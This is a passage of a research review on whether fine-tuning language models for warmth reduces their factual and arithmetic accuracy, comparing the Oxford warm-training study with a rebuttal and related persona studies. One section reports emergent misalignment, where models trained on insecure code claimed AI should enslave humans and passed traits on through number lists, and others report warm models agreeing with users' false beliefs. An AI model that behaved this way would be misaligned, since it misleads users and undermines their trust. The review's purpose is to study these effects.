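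They did fine-tune a real language model, Alpaca, but on facts instead of sums. The training questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, with 95% confidence intervals. An automatic judge marked the answers to the 164 TruthfulQA test questions, and the researchers marked the answers to 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions.

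| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |

The test questions have no factual connection with the training questions, so Joshi and colleagues attribute the change to a general switch between truthful and untruthful personas. Training on false answers clearly lowered truthfulness in the separate collection, but the gain there from training on true answers is well within the margin of error. The researchers note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so part of the 35-point gain could come from the model answering "no" by default.

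The trivia result fits the persona explanation poorly. Trivia questions rarely have a popular false answer, so training on correct answers to them should give the model little evidence of whether it is continuing a truthful author's text. Its truthfulness should have stayed about the same, but its TruthfulQA score fell by almost 15 points.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also learn to associate a meaningless tag with reliability. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights on made-up aliases for famous people. Each definition consisted of a random six-character tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate training texts contained questions about the aliases, with answers. One tag appeared only on definitions that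 agreed with those answers, and another only on definitions that contradicted them.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions without any questions. Some definitions carried each tag, and all were accurate. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better for those whose definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage.

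The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. But when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable one, a result they could not explain.

If a random string can become a sign of reliability, a writing style presumably can too. However, the experiment measured how much a model learns from a source, whereas the page explanation is about how a model answers when it imitates one. Its questions were also about people's lives and occupations, and none required a calculation.

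### Personas assigned by prompt

If models connect a character with a level of accuracy, a prompt that assigns a less accurate character should make their arithmetic worse. *Assessing the Impact of Prompting Methods on ChatGPT's Mathematical Capabilities* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, by placing different openings before mathematical problems. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (which is harder) and the mathematical parts of MMLU (which is multiple choice). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

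| Opening | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 29.2 | 79.5 |
| A person with very low confidence in maths | 58.0 | 27.0 | 74.1 |
| A person with very high confidence in maths | 74.1 | 31.6 | 62.0 |
| An accurate calculator | 51.2 | 26.8 | 79.7 |
| A person who explains no steps | 18.8 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Casual conversation | 72.8 | 29.0 | 82.8 |
| Conversation about physics | 74.5 | 28.2 | 84.8 |
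| Conversation about mathematics | 54.0 | 30.4 | 91.3 |

The low-confidence persona lowered the score on all three collections, by 24 points on GSM8K, as the page explanation would predict. But telling the model that it was an accurate calculator lowered its GSM8K score even more, by 30.8 points. A model that only imitated the character in the prompt should have become more accurate. The high-confidence persona also lowered two of the three scores.

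Casual conversation is the closest of these openings to a friendly tone. It lowered GSM8K scores by 9.2 points, but a conversation about gravity and famous physics experiments lowered them by 7.5, so most of the loss probably had little to do with the casual tone. Neither conversation lowered MATH scores much, and MMLU scores were higher after both.

The largest drop came from the persona who explains no steps, and the lack of written working explains that drop without reference to the persona's character. The calculator persona may have worked in the same way, since a calculator shows only a result. Answer lengths would help to settle this, but Chen, Wong and colleagues did not report them. Part of the drop to 20.8% on MMLU may also come from the answer format or the marking, because guessing among four options would score about 25%.

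Stereotypes can have a larger effect than confidence. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, denied that disability affects mathematical reasoning. When the prompt told it to act as a physically disabled person, it sometimes refused to answer a mathematics question, citing the disability. Its scores were on average 33% lower than with an able-bodied persona, and the bias appeared in 96% of the 24 collections of reasoning problems. The model had evidently associated a type of character with an expected level of ability. However, the average includes both refusals to calculate and wrong calculations, which are different failures.

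The effect can also be very small. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared 16 identities by the probability that a model gave to the correct one-token answer. The difference between a student described negatively and those described positively was statistically significant but averaged only 0.27 percentage points.

In the formula, a prompt supplies evidence about the kind of page, while fine-tuning changes the weights the model starts with. Persona prompts can therefore show that a model's predictions differ between characters, but not how far a given round of fine-tuning moves the model from one character to another.

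### What fine-tuning does to topic and style

There is good evidence that fine-tuning changes which kinds of text a model expects. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) fine-tuned three models, with up to 13 billion weights, on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They wanted to know how much the abstracts' topic, academic style and facts each contributed to the resulting change.

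To separate these, they had ChatGPT rewrite a thousand abstracts so that only one thing changed. One version kept the facts but put them in casual language, another turned them into rap, and others changed the topic or made the facts false. They also rewrote a thousand ordinary web pages. If x_A and x_B are two versions of the same text in styles A and B, the model's relative preference for style A is approximately the average over all the pairs of

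log p(x_A) − log p(x_B)

If this number rises during fine-tuning, the model has become more likely to produce style A. The same subtraction with true and false versions measures how much more likely the model is to produce the true one.

Most of the change came from topic and style, and only a small part came from facts. The models assigned much higher probability to biomedical topics and academic language. The probability of rap fell further than that of casual language, which is closer to academic writing. The shift towards academic style was about the same whether or not the topic was biomedical, which suggests that a model can learn a tone in one subject and use it in another.

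The models learned topic and style quickly, mostly from the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Low-rank adaptation, with only about 0.02% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights, shifted topic and style about as much as full fine-tuning did, but the model learned much less about facts. A higher learning rate made the shift in topic and style larger, and mixing in some Wikipedia text made it only slightly smaller.

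*Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) supports this with a simpler measurement, the probability that a model gives to different words after "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning on medical text raised the probability of the medical topic and lowered the probabilities of other topics. When the training text came with its topic already stated, these probabilities hardly changed, presumably because the model no longer had to learn which topic to expect.

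These results support the claim that fine-tuning raises the weight of pages with a certain tone, but they don't show that a change of tone changes accuracy. To keep their analysis simple, Zhang and Wu assume that a text's style and its facts are independent once the topic is fixed. The page explanation requires the opposite, that chatty pages contain more wrong sums than formal pages on the same topic.

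The shift may also be smaller in a conversation than in their measurements. Topic and style changed the models' predictions most in the first ten tokens of a document, where the model has little other context, and much less after the first hundred. An answer to a question about primes comes after a prompt, from which the model can already infer a good deal about the kind of text it is continuing.

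Their method could test the missing step. Researchers could write the same sums in a friendly and a formal style, each with a right and a wrong result, and check how much more likely a base model is to produce the right result than the wrong one in each style. They could then fine-tune the model for friendliness, measure how the probability it assigns to friendly text changes, and use the formula to predict the loss of accuracy before testing the model's arithmetic.

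### Narrow training that changes the character

Some models seem to take on a new character after training on one narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model.

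According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after the training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave none.

A control experiment suggests that the model responded to what the code implied about its writer. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a reason such as a class on computer security, training on the insecure answers did not make the model misaligned. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee found this result striking and took it to suggest that fine-tuning in effect infers the motives behind an answer and strengthens them.

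Another referee doubted that the models had learned misaligned personas. The bad answers appeared in a minority of responses and at a high temperature, and on one set of questions every model except GPT-4o gave them about 3% of the time or less. The referee suggested that the fine-tuning might instead have undone earlier safety training. Previous research had found that models represent refusal along a single internal direction, so narrow training could weaken it everywhere. Nature Asia also says it is unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

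In a related result, which researchers call "weird generalization", a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds gave the number of states in the United States as 38. That number was correct from 1876 to 1889. This is very close to what the formula describes, because old-fashioned bird names are more common on pages from a time when 38 was correct. But the model had to recall the number of states rather than calculate it.

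Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, discuss this result in their essay *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what that character is like.

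They also cite evidence from inside models. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found an internal direction that distinguishes the helpful Assistant from other characters, and emotional conversations could move a model along it, away from the Assistant. Training for warmth might conceivably do something similar, though that finding concerns how models behave during a conversation.

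Very little of this work involves arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues measured it in their experiments on artificial equations, and Chen, Wong and colleagues measured it in their experiments with persona prompts. The main results on emergent misalignment concern insecure code and harmful opinions, and the bird-name result concerns historical facts. These results make it more plausible that fine-tuning a model for tone could affect its answers in other subjects, but they don't establish that its arithmetic changes too.

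Marks and colleagues describe one arithmetic example. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its working that this was correct, but began its answer with "No" and corrected itself in the next sentence. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. They guess that the model predicts both that such questions are tricks and that the Assistant is knowledgeable.

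### How much the explanation rules out

The guess about trick questions shows how easily this type of explanation can fit a result after the fact. A correct answer to 3 + 5 can be explained as imitation of a knowledgeable assistant, and a wrong answer as imitation of someone who suspects a trick. If Chen, Wong and colleagues' calculator prompt had raised the score, one could say the model was imitating a calculator. Since the score fell, one could say instead that people who address a chatbot as an accurate calculator tend to appear on low-quality pages.

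Marks and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a story in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Either explanation is compatible with the view that the author is portraying a character. Marks and colleagues attribute many strange mistakes by language models, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limits of the model that portrays the Assistant. This is plausible, but it means that a wrong sum alone is hardly ever evidence against their view.

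The page explanation also overlaps with the others. If chatty pages contain less written working, a model that imitates them will skip its own working and so make more mistakes. If the usual answer to a certain question on those pages is "No", imitation will look like a change in the model's default answer. To find an effect of imitation alone, researchers would have to compare answers of the same length and format, on questions where giving the same answer every time would not score well.

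A model's character can change without any visible change in the kind of page. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that was misaligned by training on insecure code and then produced lists of numbers. The researchers removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned. A plain list of numbers has no recognizable tone, so the explanation would have to include signals that no reader can see among the features of a page.

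A more basic problem is that the explanation depends on a difference in accuracy that none of these studies measured. The 95% and 60% in the example are invented. To get real figures, someone would have to collect sums from formal and friendly pages in a pre-training collection, check the results, and compare pages on the same subject and of the same difficulty. Friendly pages might be no less accurate. Oxford researchers who trained models to be warmer have suggested a narrower link, that warm text tends to be accommodating. This would lead a model to accept a user's wrong answer more than to miscalculate.

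It's also doubtful whether a trained assistant still predicts pages in the way the formula assumes. Marks and colleagues examine the idea that fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule, with each training example as evidence about the kind of text. For a training prompt x with response y, the new weights would be

P_new(k) ∝ P_old(k) × P(y | k, x)

Taken literally, this would change the weight on each kind of page extremely fast. If each friendly reply were twice as likely on a chatty page, three of them would lower the odds of a textbook page from 4:1 to 1:2. A thousand would leave almost no weight on textbooks, and any model trained on that many would do arithmetic exactly as it is done on chatty pages. But real training changes a model in small steps, and its effect depends on settings such as the learning rate, as Zhang and Wu found for style.

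Marks and colleagues consider the Bayesian view somewhat too strong for other reasons. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless task about dice, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the same model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of this test, as a pure predictor of text should. The trained model had applied the Assistant's preferences to a passage that the Assistant was not writing.

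Other evidence suggests more continuity. When Marks and colleagues gave trained models text that wasn't formatted as a conversation, the models usually continued it much as they would have before training. Studies that compare internal features before and after training also find that most carry over, and in one case fewer than 1% were new. The trained model seems to be a modified predictor, but it isn't known how much the modification affects arithmetic.

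Reinforcement learning makes the formula harder to apply. Rewarding a model for correct results can raise the probability of the right answer on every kind of page, including friendly ones. Both terms in the formula then change, and a later shift in tone might have little effect because the gap in accuracy between kinds of page has closed. Ordinary fine-tuning could also lower the second term, the accuracy of each kind of page, by disturbing weights that the model uses for sums. A reader could not then tell from a lower score which term had changed.

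## Whether tone or mismatched data does the harm

Two groups of researchers have trained language models to be warmer and measured how their accuracy changed, but they disagree about why it fell. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, attribute the losses to the warm tone. Their study, from the University of Oxford, appeared in *Nature* in April. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that training on the same kind of conversations causes similar losses even without a change in tone. Both groups tested their models on GSM8K, so their results are also relevant to arithmetic, though neither group asked about primes.

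### The Oxford study

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They expected warmer models to be more accommodating, because people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone. If models learn this pattern from human text, training them on warm wording could also make them more accommodating.

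Ibrahim and colleagues took their training data from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They chose 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses, spread evenly over six types, including factual questions, creative writing, technical help and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its content and accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten data, going through it twice.

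The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Training the models to be warm raised the share of wrong answers by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 points.

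The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the largest increases came when researchers added personal remarks to the questions. The average gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer, but shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

GSM8K scores hardly changed. The study's preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives results for each model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when no personal remarks were added, with the four factual tests averaged.

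| Model | Factual tests, original | Factual tests, warm | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 83.0 | 67.9 | 84.9 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.7 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.5 | 73.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

GSM8K scores fell by an average of 0.8 points, and for every model the 95% confidence intervals before and after warm training overlap. Mistral-Small lost 15 points on the factual tests but less than 3 on GSM8K. Warm training therefore did not make these models worse at everything.

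The GSM8K prompt also told the models to reason step by step, whereas the factual questions resembled ordinary chat. Writing out the steps may have kept the change in tone from harming the models' arithmetic. If so, a warm model could still do worse when it answers a sum in one word. Ibrahim and colleagues also added emotional remarks and wrong beliefs only to the four factual tests. A warm model might divide as well as before and still agree with a sad user who wrongly says that 17077 is composite.

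A tendency to agree with users cannot fully explain the lower scores on the factual tests, because the plain questions contained no opinion to agree with. One example in the preprint is a question about the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part. The warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

### The controls for length, style and prompting

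The Oxford Internet Institute's short public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), states that the change in tone alone raised the rate of wrong answers. To support this claim, Ibrahim and colleagues had to rule out other effects of the training.

Differences in answer length explain little of the loss in accuracy. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and longer answers were slightly more often correct. But adding length to the regression reduced the estimated effect of warm training only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models could still have replaced useful reasoning with sympathetic remarks, because a character count doesn't distinguish between them.

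Another possibility was that fine-tuning on these conversations would reduce accuracy whatever their tone. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o produce "cold" versions of the responses that were concise, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the test condition, this training raised the share of wrong answers by up to 3 percentage points or lowered it by up to 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

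This is good evidence that the style of the answers mattered on the factual tests, because the cold and warm versions used the same conversations and, for the open models, the same training settings. But cold training also changed accuracy. In the preprint, it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain factual questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, while warm training lowered it to 73.7%. More than half of the gap of almost 12 points between the two models therefore came from the cold model's improvement. Concise, direct answers may have helped for reasons unrelated to warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways.

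Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On plain questions in the preprint, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.5%, but Llama-70B's rose from 78.1% to 82.5%. When users stated wrong beliefs, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 9.3 points and Llama-70B's rose by 0.5. They describe the effects of prompting as smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. Tone cannot be the whole explanation, because asking Llama-70B for warmth improved its accuracy on plain questions while training it for warmth reduced it.

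### Training on the original answers

Shi and colleagues wanted a control that the Oxford study lacked, a model trained on the same conversations with the original answers. They cite the Oxford preprint but do not discuss its cold-style control. They also write in their abstract that earlier studies trained models mainly on empathetic dialogue, but the Oxford conversations were mostly everyday requests.

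They built a larger ShareGPT collection of 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. The "no-tone" version kept the original ChatGPT answers, and the "warm" version rewrote them using the Oxford group's instructions for warmth. The "adaptive" version varied the tone by topic, with direct answers for mathematics and facts, firm ones for mistaken claims, professional ones for medicine and law, and warm ones for emotional subjects.

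Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |

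With 1,319 problems, two scores near 40% can differ by almost 4 points by chance, depending on which problems were chosen. The rise from 39% to 41% could therefore be chance, but the fall to 25% is well outside that margin. Training on the original answers lowered Llama's score by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27. The warm DeepSeek model lost 23 points, and someone who had trained only that model might have blamed the tone.

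Both studies tested factual accuracy with TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaged over these tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 5.9 points after training on warm answers, not far from the Oxford group's 7.43. But it fell by 6.3 points after training on the original answers, so the warm rewriting added nothing to the average loss in these models.

Shi and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to distribution shift, a difference in kind between the training text and the test questions. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while most test items are single, self-contained questions. This may explain why training on ShareGPT did harm, but it can't explain why the three versions had different effects. All three contained the same user messages, yet Llama's GSM8K score ranged from 25% to 41%, so something about the answers must have mattered.

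Whatever caused the harm did not affect all the models alike. Llama did best after warm training, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek did best after adaptive training. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that warmth is not the root cause, but in their discussion they conclude more cautiously that both the mismatched data and the choice of tone contributed.

### What the two controls compare

The total effect of warm training has three parts. Let A stand for a model's accuracy after each kind of training, and let "neutral" mean that another model has rewritten the answers without changing their tone:

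A(warm) − A(before) = [A(original) − A(before)] + [A(neutral) − A(original)] + [A(warm) − A(neutral)]

The first bracket is the effect of the conversations with their original answers, the second is the effect of a different author, and the third is the effect of tone. Shi and colleagues measured the first bracket and the sum of the other two. On GSM8K, the conversations lowered Llama's score by 14 points and the warm rewriting raised it by 16. The two changes were −27 and +4 for DeepSeek, and +1 and −4 for Qwen3.

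Ibrahim and colleagues compared models trained on warm answers with models trained on cold ones. GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers for the same conversations, so neither the conversations nor the writer can explain the gap between the models. However, moving from cold to warm is a larger change than moving from neutral to warm, and the paper compares GSM8K scores only for the original and warm models. Neither study trained a model on neutral rewrites, so neither measured the effect of moving from neutral to warm.

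The harm could depend a good deal on which model wrote the answers. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote the original ShareGPT answers, while a newer model, presumably GPT-4o in both studies, wrote the warm ones. Even when told to keep the content, a newer model may explain more clearly or fix a mistake. The Oxford group checked only 50 of the warm rewrites by hand. Earlier work on safety training found that reasoning suffered more when the examples differed more from what the model itself would have written. If GPT-4o's prose is closer to Llama's than early ChatGPT's is, having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in any tone might reduce the damage.

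The amount of training also differed. The Oxford group's models went through 1,617 conversations twice, for a total of about 3,200. Shi and colleagues' models went through 15,870, nearly five times as many, at twice the learning rate. The difference might help explain why the smaller study found so little change on GSM8K, but it does not explain why Llama lost 14 points with the original answers and none with the warm ones.

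The studies also differ in model size, since the Oxford group included much larger models. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both groups trained to be warm. Its GSM8K score changed by −1.9 points in the Oxford study and by +2 points in the later one. Both changes are within the range of chance, so the two studies agree on this model's arithmetic.

The Oxford study and Shi and colleagues marked factual tests differently. The Oxford study used GPT-4o to judge free-text answers, which could accept a correct answer surrounded by chat. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match on TriviaQA. They note that exact matching can penalize a paraphrase. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because they found that warm training made models less likely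 to follow the required format. Some of the losses Shi and colleagues measured may therefore come from changes in answer format rather than in factual accuracy.

### Llama's low starting score

Llama-3.1-8B's score of 39% before any training is suspiciously low. The Oxford group measured 77.1% for the same model on the same benchmark. In Kurtulush's experiment, the model solved 73.6% of GSM8K problems when it had room to write out its working, and 13.8% when it had to stop after 32 tokens. The 39% score falls between these two, as it would if the model wrote out its working only some of the time.

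The instructions that Shi and colleagues used make this likely. In their standard system prompt, they told the model to answer "directly and concisely". They also print a GSM8K question from another part of the study, with instructions to give the answer in a structured format containing only a number. If they used the same wording in the main test, the model had two instructions that discouraged it from writing out its working.

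Kurtulush's two figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If they applied here, a score of 39% would mean that Llama wrote out its working on about 42% of the problems. If that share dropped to about 19% after training on the original answers, the score would fall to 25% even if the model calculated as well as before. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two studies used different prompts and Shi and colleagues don't report how much working their models wrote.

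A second experiment supports the suspicion. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after ordinary test questions. On 200 GSM8K problems, adding these sentences raised the untrained Llama's accuracy from 44% to 55%. The sentences are unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic, since they contain nothing that helps solve a word problem. They may have led the model to reply more fully or to handle the answer format differently. After task-aligned training, the same sentences lowered Llama's score by 2 points in the warm version and 5 in the adaptive one.

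DeepSeek's fall from 82% to 55% may have a related cause. It is a reasoning model, and it was trained on early ChatGPT answers, which contain no separate block of reasoning. Twist and colleagues found that small reasoning models sometimes stopped writing out their reasoning after training on such answers. Without DeepSeek's responses, we can't tell whether this happened here. The network's size can't explain the loss, because Qwen3-8B, with the same number of layers and weights, showed no loss after the same training.

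### The effect of a warm prompt on arithmetic

Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts on two models without any fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: direct, concise, no emotional language | 91.5 | 39.0 |
| Lightly friendly | 89.6 | 43.6 |
| Moderately warm | 87.8 | 39.4 |
| Extremely warm | 86.1 | 39.0 |
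| The Oxford group's warm prompt | 84.6 | 64.6 |
| Warm only on emotional topics | 90.4 | 35.6 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 88.6 | 45.3 |
| Warm, with rules against agreeing with errors | 90.1 | 33.3 |

The GPT-4o-mini results are the best evidence in either study that warmth can reduce arithmetic accuracy. The model's score fell at every step as the prompts became warmer, and the total loss of 6.9 points is too large to be explained by chance in which problems were chosen. But the score also fell by 2.9 points with the prompt that put accuracy first, so some of the loss may come from using any prompt longer than the minimal one.

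In contrast, the Oxford group's warm prompt raised Llama's score from 39.0% to 64.6%, the largest change in the table. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions accidentally helped a weaker model organize its reasoning. The prompt doesn't mention reasoning, but its instruction to write naturally and conversationally could have encouraged Llama to explain its steps. By the same rough calculation, a score of 64.6% would mean that Llama wrote out its working on about 85% of the problems.

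The "extremely warm" prompt left the score at 39.0%, so warmth itself did not produce the gain. The two lowest scores came from prompts that told the model to be concise or direct on factual questions. This fits the explanation that the model does better when it writes out its working, but the prompts differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Warm training on other data

If mismatched data is the problem, training on warm answers to questions that resemble the tests should do less harm. Shi and colleagues tested this with 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of benchmarks like the ones they tested on. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers that was warm throughout and another whose tone depended on the subject.

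GSM8K scores changed little. Llama went from 39% to 38% with warm answers and 41% with adaptive ones, Qwen3 went from 83% to 79% and 80%, and DeepSeek stayed at 82% with both. DeepSeek's scores differ sharply from its ShareGPT results and show that a warm style does not have to lower a model's score on word problems.

The experiment is less informative about why the damage disappeared:

- The new data included 900 problems from the GSM8K training set and another 350 adapted from GSM8K, so a quarter of the examples gave the models practice at the test.
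- The new dataset was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT one. With the same batch size and a single pass, the models took about 150 training steps instead of about 500.
- The new training made the models less warm. On a test of counselling answers scored from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training had raised DeepSeek's score by 0.94, but warm task-aligned training raised it by only 0.09. Qwen3's score fell by 0.39.

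The study also had no version with neutral answers. Any of these differences could have protected the models' arithmetic, so we can't attribute the result solely to the match between training and test questions. Shi and colleagues consider the counselling test too narrow. Most of their other measures of empathy did show gains, though often small ones.

In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on conversations about personal feelings, with rewards mainly for empathy. Its score on the counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its GSM8K score stayed at 87%, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%. The pattern resembles the Oxford results, with lower factual accuracy but no loss on word problems, though this was a single run on one model.

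Cheung and Yang provide further evidence that the effects of warmth depend on the examples that teach it. They also started from ShareGPT and followed the Oxford group's method to make a warm version. For another version, they rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, as a person low in agreeableness might write, and paired them with warm, calming answers. They then measured how often four models complied with harmful requests.

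Ordinary warm training made two of the four models easier to misuse. The paired version made all four safer than they had been, and their answers still became warmer, so warmth and compliance don't have to rise together. But Cheung and Yang changed the users' messages and the substance of the answers as well as the tone, and they tested safety, not arithmetic. General knowledge scores fell modestly in all four models. Their results make it plausible, but don't show, that choosing examples carefully could also protect accuracy.

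### What would separate tone from data

Neither study shows that warmth reliably lowers accuracy on arithmetic. The Oxford group found no clear change on GSM8K in any of its five models. In Shi and colleagues' study, only DeepSeek lost much accuracy after warm training, and it lost even more after training on the original answers. GPT-4o-mini did get worse as its prompts became warmer, but prompting doesn't alter weights, and Llama improved with the same warm prompt that hurt GPT-4o-mini the most. The Oxford group's case is much stronger for factual questions, where training larger models on cold and warm answers to the same conversations led to clearly different results.

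A better experiment would have one model write neutral, warm and cold answers to the same ShareGPT conversations, with the same facts and the same amount of working in each. Researchers would train a separate copy of a model on each set of answers, and another on the original answers, all for the same number of steps. They would then repeat the experiment with a second collection of questions closer to the tests. If the warm copies did worse than the neutral ones on both collections, tone would be responsible. If the neutral and warm copies lost the same amount of accuracy after training on ShareGPT and none after training on the second collection, mismatched data would be the cause.

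The tests should include sums that the model answers in a single token, word problems that it can work through in steps, and equal numbers of primes and composites without small factors. Including a wrong answer from the user in some of these questions would show whether a warm model calculates badly or merely agrees with the user.

Both studies could also have missed a real loss of 2 points, because comparing two models on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, with scores near 80%, has a margin of error of about 3 points. A program can quickly generate 10,000 sums, which would reduce the margin to about 1 point. Training several copies of each model would show how much the scores vary between runs.

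## Whether the ability is lost or only unused

A model that gives more wrong answers after fine-tuning may have lost some of its skill, or it may still have the skill but no longer use it. Repeating the same questions in the same words can't show which has happened, because the wrong answers look the same in both cases. The two cases differ in what it takes to bring the right answers back.

If the training overwrote the skill, restoring it should take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If the skill is only unused, a different prompt or a few training steps should be enough. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace the distinction between stored and accessible memories to psychology, as far back as Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885. Relearning speed gives a measure of it, known as savings:

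savings = 1 − N_again / N_first

N_again is the number of training steps that the fine-tuned model needs to reach a given accuracy, and N_first is the number that a model without the skill needs. Savings near 1 suggest that the skill survived, and savings near 0 that it is gone. The two models have to be similar in every other way, because a model that already handles digits and English will learn multiplication faster than a blank network, even if it could never multiply before.

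### Restoring a skill with a different prompt

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argue that a model infers the task from the prompt and then performs it, and that fine-tuning mainly changes the inference. They tested the idea on synthetic linear regression problems. In language models, they recovered abilities through conjugate prompting, which makes the prompt less like the fine-tuning data.

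These invented figures illustrate how fine-tuning could leave a model's ability to multiply intact but make the model use it less often. Suppose a model multiplies correctly 90% of the time when a question leads it to calculate, and never otherwise. Before fine-tuning, 95% of questions in a chatty style lead it to calculate, so it scores 85.5% on them. If training for friendliness lowers that share to 40%, the score falls to 36%. Wording the same questions like an exam, which the friendly training examples never did, might bring the share back to 90% and the score to 81%.

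A new prompt can only restore a skill that the model once had. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued about GPT-4, neither the March 2023 snapshot nor the June one could recognize composites such as 17063, so no prompt could have restored that ability in June.

### A wrapper over a surviving skill

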